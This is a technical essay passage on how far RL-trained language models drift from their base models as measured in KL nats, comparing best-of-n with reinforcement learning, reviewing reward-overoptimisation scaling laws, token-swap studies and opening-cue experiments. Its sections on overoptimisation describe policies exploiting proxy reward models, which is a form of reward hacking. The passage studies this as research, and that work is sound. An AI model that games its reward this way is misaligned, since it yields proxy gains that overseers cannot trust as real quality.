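new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e), where e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL.

The controller limits e to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1 per cent, which pulls the policy back slightly. If the policy is too close to the base, β falls and lets it move further away. The limit on e means β can change by at most 2 per cent per step, so it takes at least 35 steps to double. The 6 and 10 nats in the table are targets the researchers chose for this controller, so they don't show how far training would have moved the policy without it.

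### Training without a penalty

Developers later replaced controllers with small fixed penalties, then removed the penalty in many RLVR recipes. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed it so that reinforcement learning would improve the model faster, and the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 do not keep a copy of the base model to compare against. For TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-workers found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set the penalty to zero.

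In TMax, the drift that caused trouble was between the policy that generated the samples and the policy being trained, rather than between the trained policy and the base. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and the training program can update the weights in the meantime. The software that generates the text also computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Lambert reports that instability increased past 10 turns and did not appear below 5.

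Several newer methods therefore exclude tokens from the update when the two sets of probabilities differ too much. Like PPO's built-in limit, this keeps the policy near its recent versions but does not keep it near its base.

A policy trained without the penalty does not necessarily move far from its base. Lambert shows a run that applied reinforcement learning without a penalty directly to OLMo-2-7B, an open pretrained model. Over about a million training episodes, the reward climbed while the divergence rose and then fluctuated. He calls this a healthy shape and notes that a very large divergence usually means a bug or a broken model. The divergence may stay limited partly because reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own samples, which seems to favour solutions close to the base.

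Developers who don't keep a copy of the base model during training get no divergence curve unless someone computes it separately. The distance from the base is therefore least likely to be recorded for the models that are free to move furthest from it.

### Why two figures are seldom comparable

Noise is mostly a problem when the divergence is small. If the log ratios of a policy's responses follow a bell curve, their standard deviation at a divergence of D nats is √(2D). At 0.1 nats that is 0.45, more than four times the divergence itself, so a single response will often give a negative estimate. At 168 nats it is 18, about a tenth of the divergence, so even a few dozen responses give a fairly good estimate. When two studies disagree about a large divergence, a difference in what they measured is a more likely cause than noise.

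One such difference is the choice of prompts. A policy could be 1 nat from its base on 90% of prompts and 91 nats away on the rest, and the published average would be 10 nats. Best-of-n would need about seven samples to match the divergence on the first group and about 10⁴⁰ on the second, so no single sampling budget corresponds to the average. The model that Huan and colleagues trained moved more than four times as far per token on mathematics as on instructions, so its distance depends on the test used.

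Studies also measure distance from different starting models. Huan and colleagues started from a model that had only been pretrained. Stiennon and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, started from models that had already learned to imitate good answers. Coste and colleagues call their starting model pretrained, although they had first fine-tuned it on 10,000 demonstrations.

Suppose that a pretrained model follows a Reddit post with a proper summary one time in a hundred, and that supervised fine-tuning makes it do so every time without changing the summaries themselves. The fine-tuned model then has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the pretrained model. A study that measures divergence from the fine-tuned model leaves out this step, which a study that starts from the pretrained model would include. Readers cannot correct for the difference by adding the divergence from the missing stage,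 because KL divergences from successive stages do not in general sum to the total.

Finally, the figures depend on the sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the token probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the model always writes the most probable token. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* built a temperature of 0.7 into its base for the continuation tasks, so its 6 and 10 nats are measured from a model that was already sharper than usual. Stiennon and colleagues penalised divergence under ordinary sampling, but in their final evaluations people judged summaries written at temperature zero.

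Setting the temperature to zero can move a language model far from its base distribution without any training. Suppose the base gives its most probable token a probability of one half at every step. A 40-token summary written at temperature zero then has a probability of about one in a trillion under ordinary sampling, and a policy that always writes it is about 28 nats from the base.

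## Does a nat spent by reinforcement learning buy as much reward?

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its base than best-of-n can, but the extra distance is useful only if it brings extra reward. In 2022, Gao and colleagues optimised against the same reward models with both methods and plotted the gold reward against the divergence from the base. Reinforcement learning needed far more nats for the same gain in reward. Later theory suggests that this is because best-of-n gets nearly as much reward from each nat as any policy could, while a trained policy can also change in ways that don't affect reward.

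### The 2022 experiment

The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, and the prompts were written instructions for many kinds of language task. The gold reward came from a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised against the proxies with PPO and with best-of-n. They scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1 and shifted them so that the base policy's average was zero.

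One of their examples is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the one that a proxy with 12 million parameters scored highest was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge but which had a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores can vary erratically like this on a single question, but the average over many questions rose smoothly and then fell.

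Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the average gold reward R for each method, writing d for the square root of the KL divergence:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), with a reward of α²/(4β), and the reinforcement learning peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a reward of β times that distance.

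Invented coefficients show how different the curves can be. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, best-of-n peaks at 9 nats with a gold reward of 0.9. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.2, reinforcement learning peaks at the same reward but at 20 nats. Best-of-n then falls back to the base's average reward at 36 nats, and reinforcement learning does so at about 150.

The researchers chose the formula for the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The curve then predicted new results well up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve to the early part of each run and checked it against the rest. This is a weaker test, because they had already seen such data when they chose the formula. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the base, where its slope is infinite. They tried alternatives without this flaw, but those extrapolated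 worse or needed an extra coefficient.

With larger proxies, β fell smoothly for both methods, so the model could move farther from its base before the gold reward declined. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size.

### Nats or proxy score

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against divergence, reinforcement learning was slower than best-of-n both to improve and to overoptimise. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy score, though reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold early on, so it needed a higher proxy score to match the gold reward of best-of-n. Later it reached a higher gold peak.

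A simple model of the proxy helps to explain the resemblance. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise and that both follow bell curves. A response whose proxy score is x above average then has an expected gold score above average by

x · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, the gold score rises by half as much as the proxy score. The formula doesn't depend on divergence, so it applies to any method that selects on the proxy score and changes nothing else, such as best-of-n. A trained policy may also change the relation between proxy and gold scores, which might explain its larger early gap.

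In this model, the gold reward cannot fall as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the observed fall mainly to the proxy failing on responses unlike those it was trained on. For instance, a proxy might learn to prefer longer answers because longer answers were always better in its training data.

The difference between the two plots is why they advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. A policy can add nats by changing in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding very few nats. OpenAI put this as "not all nats are equal", and described best-of-n as more efficient per nat than reinforcement learning at small divergences but less compute-efficient at large ones.

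Efficiency per nat can also mislead when the reward is measured by the proxy. In one experiment, adding a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward at that divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, which were mostly defaults.

### What later work has repeated

Coste and colleagues reproduced the general pattern with open models. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in most experiments, flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers. They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats, which took about 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts. Their results do not establish how much less reward reinforcement learning gains per nat, because their divergences for the two methods are on different scales.

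*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) repeats the reinforcement learning half of the experiment with OPT, another open model family. The policy and the proxy each had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Under ordinary PPO, the gold reward again rose and then fell as the divergence grew. So there is good evidence that overoptimisation occurs in other models, but less evidence that the exact curves or the size of the difference between the methods stay the same.

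The most recent follow-up is *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026). They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. They reweighted these responses by the exponential of the proxy score instead of training a policy. The reweighted responses approximate the reward-tilted distribution that penalised reinforcement learning aims for. They varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward reached with each proxy.

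That peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The same form fitted best-of-n and the reweighted samples almost equally well. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, it explained 99 per cent of the variation for both, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well. This suggests that the ideal target of reinforcement learning behaves much like best-of-n, and that the extra nats in the 2022 runs came from how training moved the policy. The evidence is indirect because no policy was trained.

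### Why best-of-n is hard to beat

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the policy with the highest win rate at a given divergence, assuming that rewards are continuous and never tie. This policy multiplies the base probability of a response at reward quantile u by e^(cu) and renormalises, where the constant c sets the divergence.

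Best-of-n multiplies the base probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is proportional to e^((n − 1)·log u). Near the top of the range, where most of the winners lie, log u is close to u − 1, so best-of-n's weighting has nearly the same shape as the best policy's. Gui and colleagues find that the difference in win rate is largest at n = 2, where it is still below one percentage point. At best-of-2's divergence of 0.19 nats, best-of-2 wins 66.7 per cent of the time and the best policy wins 67.6 per cent. At best-of-64's divergence, both win 98.5 per cent of the time to one decimal place.

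The win rate ignores how much better the winning response is. For average reward, the best policy at a given divergence is the reward-tilted distribution, and there is an exact way to count the nats that another policy wastes. Take any policy π, and let π* be the reward-tilted distribution with the same average reward. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(π* ‖ π₀) + KL(π ‖ π*).

This holds because the log ratio of π* to the base depends only on the reward, so it has the same average under π and π*. The first term on the right is the least divergence needed to reach that much reward. The second is the excess, which equals the divergence of π from π*.

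Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, use a closely related result to compare best-of-n with the reward-tilted distribution. They prove that if a policy diverges from the base model no more than the tilted distribution does, and its average reward is lower by ε, then its divergence from the tilted distribution is at most ε/β nats. To show that best-of-n's average reward is only slightly lower, they make two strong assumptions: that the model draws every token independently from one fixed distribution, and that the reward of a response is the sum of separate rewards for its tokens.

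Under these assumptions, if best-of-n uses enough samples to match the tilted distribution's divergence from the base model, the divergence per token between the two output distributions shrinks to zero as responses grow longer. For m tokens at δ nats each, this takes n = e^(mδ) samples. The total divergence between the two may still grow, but more slowly than the length.

The required n is often too large to be practical. Huan and colleagues measured 0.084 nats per token on mathematics, and at that rate a 500-token response requires an n of about 10¹⁸.

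Real models do not choose their tokens independently. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The reward must still be a sum of terms that each depend on a short stretch of text. That could include a reward for avoiding repeated phrases, but not one for a correct final answer.

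They also show that, for a one-step output with a continuous reward, the two distributions are identical if and only if there is a highest possible reward and the amount by which responses fall short of it follows an exponential distribution. This may explain why Yang and colleagues found that the two methods never differed by more than 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000 when they generated random base distributions and rewards over more than 1,000 outcomes. Their rewards were logarithms of random probabilities. If they drew those probabilities uniformly before normalising them, the rewards would have almost exactly this exponential shape. For rewards that follow a bell curve, the difference at n = 64 is about 0.4 nats.

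### An example with irrelevant changes

Suppose the rewards of the base's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward-tilted distribution shifts this curve upwards, and a shift of μ gives a KL divergence of μ²/2 nats from the base. This is the smallest KL divergence that can raise the average reward by μ.

| Samples (n) | Divergence of best-of-n | Average reward, in standard deviations | Least divergence that could give that reward |
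|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 1.03 | 0.53 nats |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 1.77 | 1.56 nats |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 2.34 | 2.75 nats |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 3.24 | 5.25 nats |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 4.27 | 9.12 nats |

Best-of-n wastes less than one nat in every row.

Now suppose that training produces a policy with the same average reward as best-of-64, but also gives it 50 habits that don't affect the reward, such as using more commas or opening with a greeting. Each habit is a feature that is normally distributed under the base and independent of the reward and the other features. Training shifts each feature by one standard deviation, which adds half a nat to the policy's distance from the base. The policy is then 2.75 nats from the base because of the reward and another 25 because of the habits, or about 28 in total.

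Best-of-n would need about 3 trillion samples to match that divergence, but only 64 to match the reward. At the prices assumed earlier, an answer would cost about $15 billion with 3 trillion samples and 32 cents with 64. By the identity above, the 25 nats are exactly the policy's distance from the efficient policy with the same reward.

The example is artificial, since real features of text are not independent and some may matter to readers even if the reward ignores them. In the 2022 runs, reinforcement learning used many more nats than best-of-n but reached a higher peak gold reward. Nats that look wasted when measured against the proxy may therefore have raised the gold reward. We would have to measure how much of a real policy's divergence is irrelevant.

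### WebGPT

People's preferences can be used to compare reinforcement learning with sampling without estimating divergence. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) trained a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters to answer questions by searching the web, quoting passages and then writing an answer. The base was a version trained to imitate people doing the same task. The paper optimised this base against one reward model, once with PPO and once with best-of-64.

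People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the base model's 68 per cent of the time, and those of the policy trained by reinforcement learning 58 per cent of the time. On the reward model's log-odds scale, these preferences correspond to gains of 0.75 and 0.32. By that measure, best-of-64 gained more than twice as much as reinforcement learning, at a divergence from the base of no more than 3.2 nats.

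However, some of the sampler's gain may come from better information, an advantage it would not have when generating plain text without browsing. Each of its 64 attempts browsed separately, so together they could visit many more websites, and the reward model evaluated what they had found only after they finished.

Nakano and colleagues mention two further reasons for the difference. They had trained the reward model mostly on answers from the imitating model and from best-of-n, which may have made it harder to exploit with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also requires hyperparameter tuning, which best-of-n does not. The base mattered too, since tuning the imitating model more carefully closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and the trained policy.

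Applying best-of-n to the trained policy gave little improvement over applying it to the base. Both methods optimised against the same reward model, so their gains may have overlapped. Nakano and colleagues add that reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, which gives best-of-n less to choose from. They found reinforcement learning somewhat useful when little compute was available for each answer.

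The reward model probably limited the result more than the divergence did. Judged by the reward model, the best of 64 answers should beat a fresh answer from the base model up to 98.5 per cent of the time, whereas people preferred it only 68 per cent of the time. Part of the gap is noise in human judgements, but with a better reward model, people could have preferred the chosen answer considerably more often at the same divergence.

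### What more nats make possible

Divergence does put a ceiling on reward. Aouad and colleagues prove that if the rewards of the base's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a policy at K nats can raise the average reward by at most σ·√(2K). Their proof starts from a general inequality, which says that for any positive number t the gain is at most

K/t + tσ²/2.

This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives the ceiling. The ceiling is 3.5 standard deviations at 6 nats, 4.5 at 10 nats and 7.7 at 30 nats. A policy with five times the divergence of best-of-1,000 can therefore have a little over twice the reward if it reaches the ceiling, but it can also have less reward than the base.

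The data used to train the proxy also limits the gain. In the same theoretical model, M comparisons can support a gain of at most σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With the 90,000 comparisons of the 2022 experiment, and p at its maximum of 1, the logarithm is about 12. Divergence beyond about 12 nats would then add no further gain, whichever method produced it, and the useful limit could be as low as 6. OpenAI found that the true reward peaked at around 10 nats, which fits this range. The agreement may be partly luck, because the theoretical model treats the rewards of different responses as independent, whereas a real reward model can generalise from the responses it has seen to similar ones.

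The ceilings for bell curves do not apply when success is all or nothing and the base rarely succeeds. Suppose the base solves a problem once in a million attempts. A policy that always solves it must be at least 13.8 nats from the base. Best-of-1,000 solves it about once in a thousand tries, and best-of-n needs nearly 700,000 samples to reach a 50 per cent chance.

Best-of-n with random tie-breaking is perfectly efficient here, because it multiplies the probability of every correct answer by one factor and that of every wrong answer by another, as the reward-tilted distribution does. But with 1,000 samples it moves only 0.006 nats, because nearly every batch contains only wrong answers. The trained policy's extra nats all go toward raising reward. A different policy at the same 13.8 nats could have only the reward of best-of-64, along with 22 irrelevant habits, and a developer could match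 that reward by sampling for 32 cents an answer.

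## Which part of the divergence does the work?

Much of a trained policy's distance from the base may come from changes that don't increase the reward, like the 50 irrelevant habits in the earlier example. Huan and colleagues had already compared trained models with their bases token by token. In 2026 other researchers used similar comparisons to test which changes matter, and found that a small share of the tokens accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. In some models, the first few words of the answer are enough to produce most of the gain.

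### Swapping tokens between two models

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by RLVR, one using DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and the other using SimpleRL, which restricts training more tightly. The trained models answered problems from AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. At each position in the answers, the study measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base and trained models' next-token probabilities. This divergence is a symmetrical variant of KL that cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. It was close to zero at more than 83 per cent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 per cent for SimpleRL.

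They then tested whether the remaining positions mattered. They generated answers with the base model, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the divergence passed a threshold. They also ran the reverse test, putting base-model tokens into the trained model's answers. The counts below exclude swaps where both models chose the same token.

| Test on AIME 2024 | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
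|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL tokens put into base answers | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| DAPO tokens put into base answers | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| Base tokens put into SimpleRL answers | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base tokens put into DAPO answers | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

So a few per cent of the tokens accounted for the whole gain, and reversing a similar share removed it. Accuracy changed gradually as the program made more swaps, which suggests that the gain comes from many decisions spread through the answer.

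Training can change few tokens and still produce a large divergence. If the 280 DAPO tokens were on average twice as likely under the trained model as under the base, they alone would contribute 280 · log 2, or 194 nats. Yet where the models differed strongly, more than 80 per cent of the DAPO model's most likely tokens were among the base's top three, and only about 5 per cent had a base probability below 1 per cent. The base could easily have produced most of these tokens individually, but sampling from it would almost never produce the whole series.

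The swaps may also leave the base some distance from the trained policy. For a version of the test that uses KL as the threshold, Meng and colleagues prove that the remaining distance is at most the threshold times the average number of tokens not swapped. With a threshold of 0.01 nats and 3,000 such tokens, the limit is 30 nats. A mixed policy could therefore match the trained model's accuracy while remaining far from it. However, the trained model has to run throughout to decide where to swap and which tokens to insert, so the experiment locates the gain but doesn't provide a way to get it with less compute.

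*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), from the same team at Alibaba, compares ways of finding the tokens that matter. In one, the program draws a token from the base and computes the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the base. If this is far below zero, training has made the token much less likely, and the program draws a replacement from the trained model. Replacing about 10 per cent of tokens this way matched the trained model's accuracy on AIME 2024 for several pairs of models, including one from Huan and colleagues.

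Choosing positions by KL divergence took more replacements, and choosing them by the base model's uncertainty took more still. Random replacement raised accuracy much more slowly. A large KL divergence at a position means that the two models' distributions differ there, but both models may still give high probability to the token the base has just sampled. Some of the replacements chosen by KL divergence are therefore unnecessary.

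To explain why so few tokens change, the paper starts with the size of the training update. For a sampled token with probability π, the update changes the model's output scores in proportion to 1 − π. This factor is 0.01 for a token at 99 per cent and 0.9 for one at 10 per cent, so training barely changes choices the model already makes confidently. Unlikely tokens also seem to be necessary for learning. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on samples that excluded the least likely 5 per cent of the probability at each step, it ended up substantially less accurate.

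### The first few words

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found a more concentrated effect in Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B. They trained both base models on 7,500 mathematics problems without a KL penalty and measured the KL divergence at each position in the trained models' answers. The divergence peaked within the first two tokens and was small afterwards.

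Training made particular openings much more likely. Olmo's probability of opening with a full stop, a blank line and then "Okay" rose from 0.14 to 0.65. (The full stop completes the last sentence of the prompt.) Qwen's probability of opening with "Alright," rose from 0.04 to 0.58.

The researchers then gave these openings to the base models and let them continue. On MATH-500, Olmo's accuracy rose from 42 to 78 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a released version trained by reinforcement learning. Qwen's rose from 72 to 87 per cent, level with its trained version. The openings contain no worked example and no instruction to reason.

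For Olmo, they also had one model begin the answer and the other finish it, switching two tokens after the first blank line.

| Opening written by | Rest written by | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% | 4,625 |
| Base | Trained model | 43.7% | 8,380 |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% | 9,408 |
| Trained model | Base | 77.7% | 6,831 |

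When the base model wrote the opening, the trained model continued it at nearly twice the length the base did but scored only two points higher, which is within sampling error. When the trained model wrote the opening, the base did at least as well as the trained model. After the opening, training made the answers on this test longer but not noticeably more accurate.

A model that always starts with an opening of base probability p, and otherwise continues as the base would, is −log p nats from the base by the conditioning rule. That is about 2 nats for the Olmo opening and 3.2 for the Qwen one, and best-of-n can reach both with a practical number of samples. The trained models are probably much further away, because small differences accumulate over long answers. At 0.001 nats per token, 9,000 tokens would add 9 nats. Most of the divergence may therefore come after the opening, even though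 the per-token divergence peaks there.

### A cue costs nothing to sample

A developer would have to draw about seven answers to get one with the Olmo opening by chance, but can type the opening in without drawing any. The difference is greater for "Okay" placed directly after the prompt, without the full stop and blank line. Wang and colleagues put its average base probability at 1.3 in 100,000, and none of 2,000 ordinary answers began with it. A policy that always starts this way is about 11 nats from the base, and it would take about 77,000 draws from the base to get that opening once. When the researchers typed it in, accuracy was 74.9 per cent.

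KL divergence therefore measures how long a behaviour would take to turn up by chance, which may have little to do with how hard it is to produce. An experiment on Olmo's training data shows this difference. "Okay" opens 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning examples in the middle stage of that training. Wang and colleagues repeated part of this stage after replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data. Using "chicken" as a cue then gave 37 per cent accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 2 per cent after training on the original data.

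The old cue also kept working, although the retrained model was about 300,000 times less likely to produce it. Its probability fell from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million, or from 1.9 to 14.5 nats of surprisal. When the researchers supplied the cue, accuracy was 38 per cent, slightly higher than the 32 per cent it gave with the original data.

A cue also lets best-of-n get further from the base, because the developer can draw all n samples from the cued model, and the two divergences add. Best-of-1,000 on answers that start with the bare "Okay" can end up about 17 nats from the original base, 11 from the cue and 6 from selection. Without the cue, best-of-n would need around 70 million samples to reach 17 nats.

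Finding a good cue takes a one-off round of sampling. Wang and colleagues took 20 openings that the base was fairly likely to write and used each to sample 16 answers to each of 30 problems, for 9,600 answers in all. They kept the opening whose answers agreed with each other most, which didn't require knowing the correct answers. For Olmo, the result was within 1.1 percentage points of the best of 500 openings.

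Without a cue, Olmo-3-7B needed a majority vote among nine answers, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match the accuracy of a single cued answer. Qwen3-14B needed 18 answers and 8.7 times as many tokens. But not every opening helps. Ten random openings left Olmo's accuracy between 27 and 47 per cent.

### Where the cue stops working

The same search found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy stayed at 2 per cent or below with every opening tried on the same prompt. Worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy to 19 per cent, and adding the cues then lowered it slightly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which writes out solutions without a cue, gained only 2 or 3 points from the cues. If cues work through associations in the training data, as the chicken experiment indicates, one would expect their effects to vary this much between models.

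Another limit is that the cued base falls behind on harder problems. On AIME 2024, the released trained version of Olmo-3-7B solved 35 per cent of problems and the cued base solved 23 per cent. AIME has only 30 problems a year, but the trained version also led in 2025, by 30 per cent to 23. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the cued base led by 86 per cent to 60. The changes after the opening may therefore contribute more when a problem takes many correct steps. That would fit the results of Meng and colleagues, who needed many swaps per answer to recover the larger gains on AIME.

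Training may also make a good opening likely only for the prompts used in training. A trained version of Olmo-3-32B solved 90 per cent of MATH-500 under its training prompt and 54 per cent under a differently worded one. With a cue, it solved 92 per cent under the second prompt.

These experiments all apply reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model and test mostly mathematics. Commercial models go through several stages of training, and Wang and colleagues accept that those stages may add abilities that no cue would bring out. When they tried the Olmo cue on two versions that had been through such stages, it added 1.6 points to one and nothing to the other. This work therefore doesn't show that a few opening words could replace the training of a current frontier model.

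### Length, variety and forgetting

Some of the divergence that does not raise the reward changes the model in other ways, and KL is a poor guide to how much these changes matter. Gui and colleagues, for example, found changes in the length of trained models' answers that the estimated KL did not reveal. This can happen because a large change in length may add little KL. Suppose the base stops after any given token with probability 1 in 500, so its answers average 500 tokens. If training lowers that probability to 1 in 1,000 and changes nothing else, the average length doubles and the computing bill rises, but the KL from the base is only 0.3 nats. For a policy about 10 nats from its base, a KL estimate from a few dozen answers would have an error larger than that.

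A policy can also lose much of the base's variety with little divergence. By the conditioning rule, a policy that keeps only ways of answering that total 1% of the base's probability has moved only 4.6 nats.

Changing fewer tokens does not preserve variety either. Meng and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B whose training differed in how far a single update could raise a token's probability. Training with the stricter limit changed the next-token probabilities at fewer positions. But where it changed them strongly, the probability became much more concentrated, leaving fewer likely continuations.

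Forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning, seems to follow KL more closely. In the 2025 paper *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either reinforcement learning or supervised training, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. For the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training.

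To find out why, they trained many versions of a small image classifier to label handwritten digits, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even number. A classifier can satisfy this rule in many ways, some much closer to its original behaviour than others. When they plotted the loss on an older task against the KL divergence on the new task, the results from every training method followed a single curve, which explained 96 per cent of the variation. For the language models the fit was looser, at 71 per cent.

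Their KL puts the base first, the reverse of the usual order here. That direction suits the purpose because the KL becomes large when the fine-tuned model stops doing things the base did. However, it also means their results cannot be compared with the divergences in earlier sections.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own samples. Each update shifts probability among answers the model already gives, so training tends to settle on a solution near the base model. Supervised training pulls the model towards the answers in its data, however unlikely they were under the base model. In the digit experiment, the researchers also calculated the correct labelling closest to the original classifier and used it for supervised training. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which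 is good evidence that the distance from the base model matters more than the training method.

Token-level comparisons also show that reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to its base than supervised fine-tuning, the usual alternative, does. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 of another model's answers and found large shifts at many more token positions than after reinforcement learning. Even so, reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its base than best-of-n sampling can.

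### Telling useful nats from wasted ones

One way to test whether some of the divergence is unnecessary is to look for a policy that earns the same reward with less of it. Wang and colleagues came close to doing this when they used ten mathematics problems to edit a single weight matrix in the last layer of each model, until the model wrote the cue by itself 95 per cent of the time. The edited models were about as accurate as models given the cue. Olmo's perplexity on ordinary web text, which measures how badly the model predicts that text, rose by 0.04 per cent with the edit and by 0.41 per cent with reinforcement learning. This suggests that much of what training changed was unnecessary for the gain in accuracy, although both increases are tiny and perplexity on web text is not the divergence on mathematics problems.

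Another way is to undo the shifts token by token and record how many nats each reversal removes. The existing swap experiments count tokens, so they don't show whether the useful 8 per cent of positions hold most of the divergence or only a small part. Adding up the log ratios would settle that for a given model and test. The researcher would have to measure the divergence again after each round of reversals, since changing an early token changes what the model writes afterwards. If accuracy held up until only a few nats remained, the rest of the divergence would have been unnecessary for that test.

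## Can repeated sampling from the base match what training achieves?

A sampler can match a trained model's accuracy without copying its wording, because it only has to find correct answers. If the base solves a problem with probability p, then by the conditioning rule, always solving it requires a KL divergence of −log p nats from the base. A program can do this by drawing answers from the base and checking each one until it finds a correct one, which takes 1/p draws on average.

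A policy that always solves a problem the base solves once in 256 attempts must therefore be at least 5.5 nats from the base. For a problem the base solves once in 1,024 attempts, the minimum is 6.9 nats. Matching a model that is often wrong requires a smaller shift. A policy that solves the one-in-256 problem half the time can be as close as 2.1 nats. These minimums don't depend on how far the trained model itself has moved. Huan and colleagues' mathematics model was about 168 nats from its base for a 2,000-token solution, but many of the problems it solved may have required a shift of only a few nats.

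Researchers use pass@k to measure how many problems a base model can solve through repeated sampling. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a problem has probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1/256, 256 samples give a 63 per cent chance of at least one correct answer.

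### Where the base catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by RLVR. The mathematics tests used Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, up to 32 billion parameters, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to AIME. Other tests covered programming and problems with images. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

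In a more controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH with six algorithms and no KL penalty. One of them, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. The table shows results for three of the algorithms on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Model | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH-500, k = 1 | MATH-500, k = 256 |
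|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 97.2% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 96.4% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, three times as many steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

At 256 samples, the first three trained models are within about two points of the base, and all three are slightly ahead of it on MATH-500. These figures are stronger evidence that the base catches up with the trained models than that it overtakes them. The base clearly leads only the model trained longest, by about 5 points on the Omni-MATH problems. Compared with the shorter GRPO run, the extra training lowered that model's score by about 4 points at k = 256 and raised it by 3 points at k = 1.

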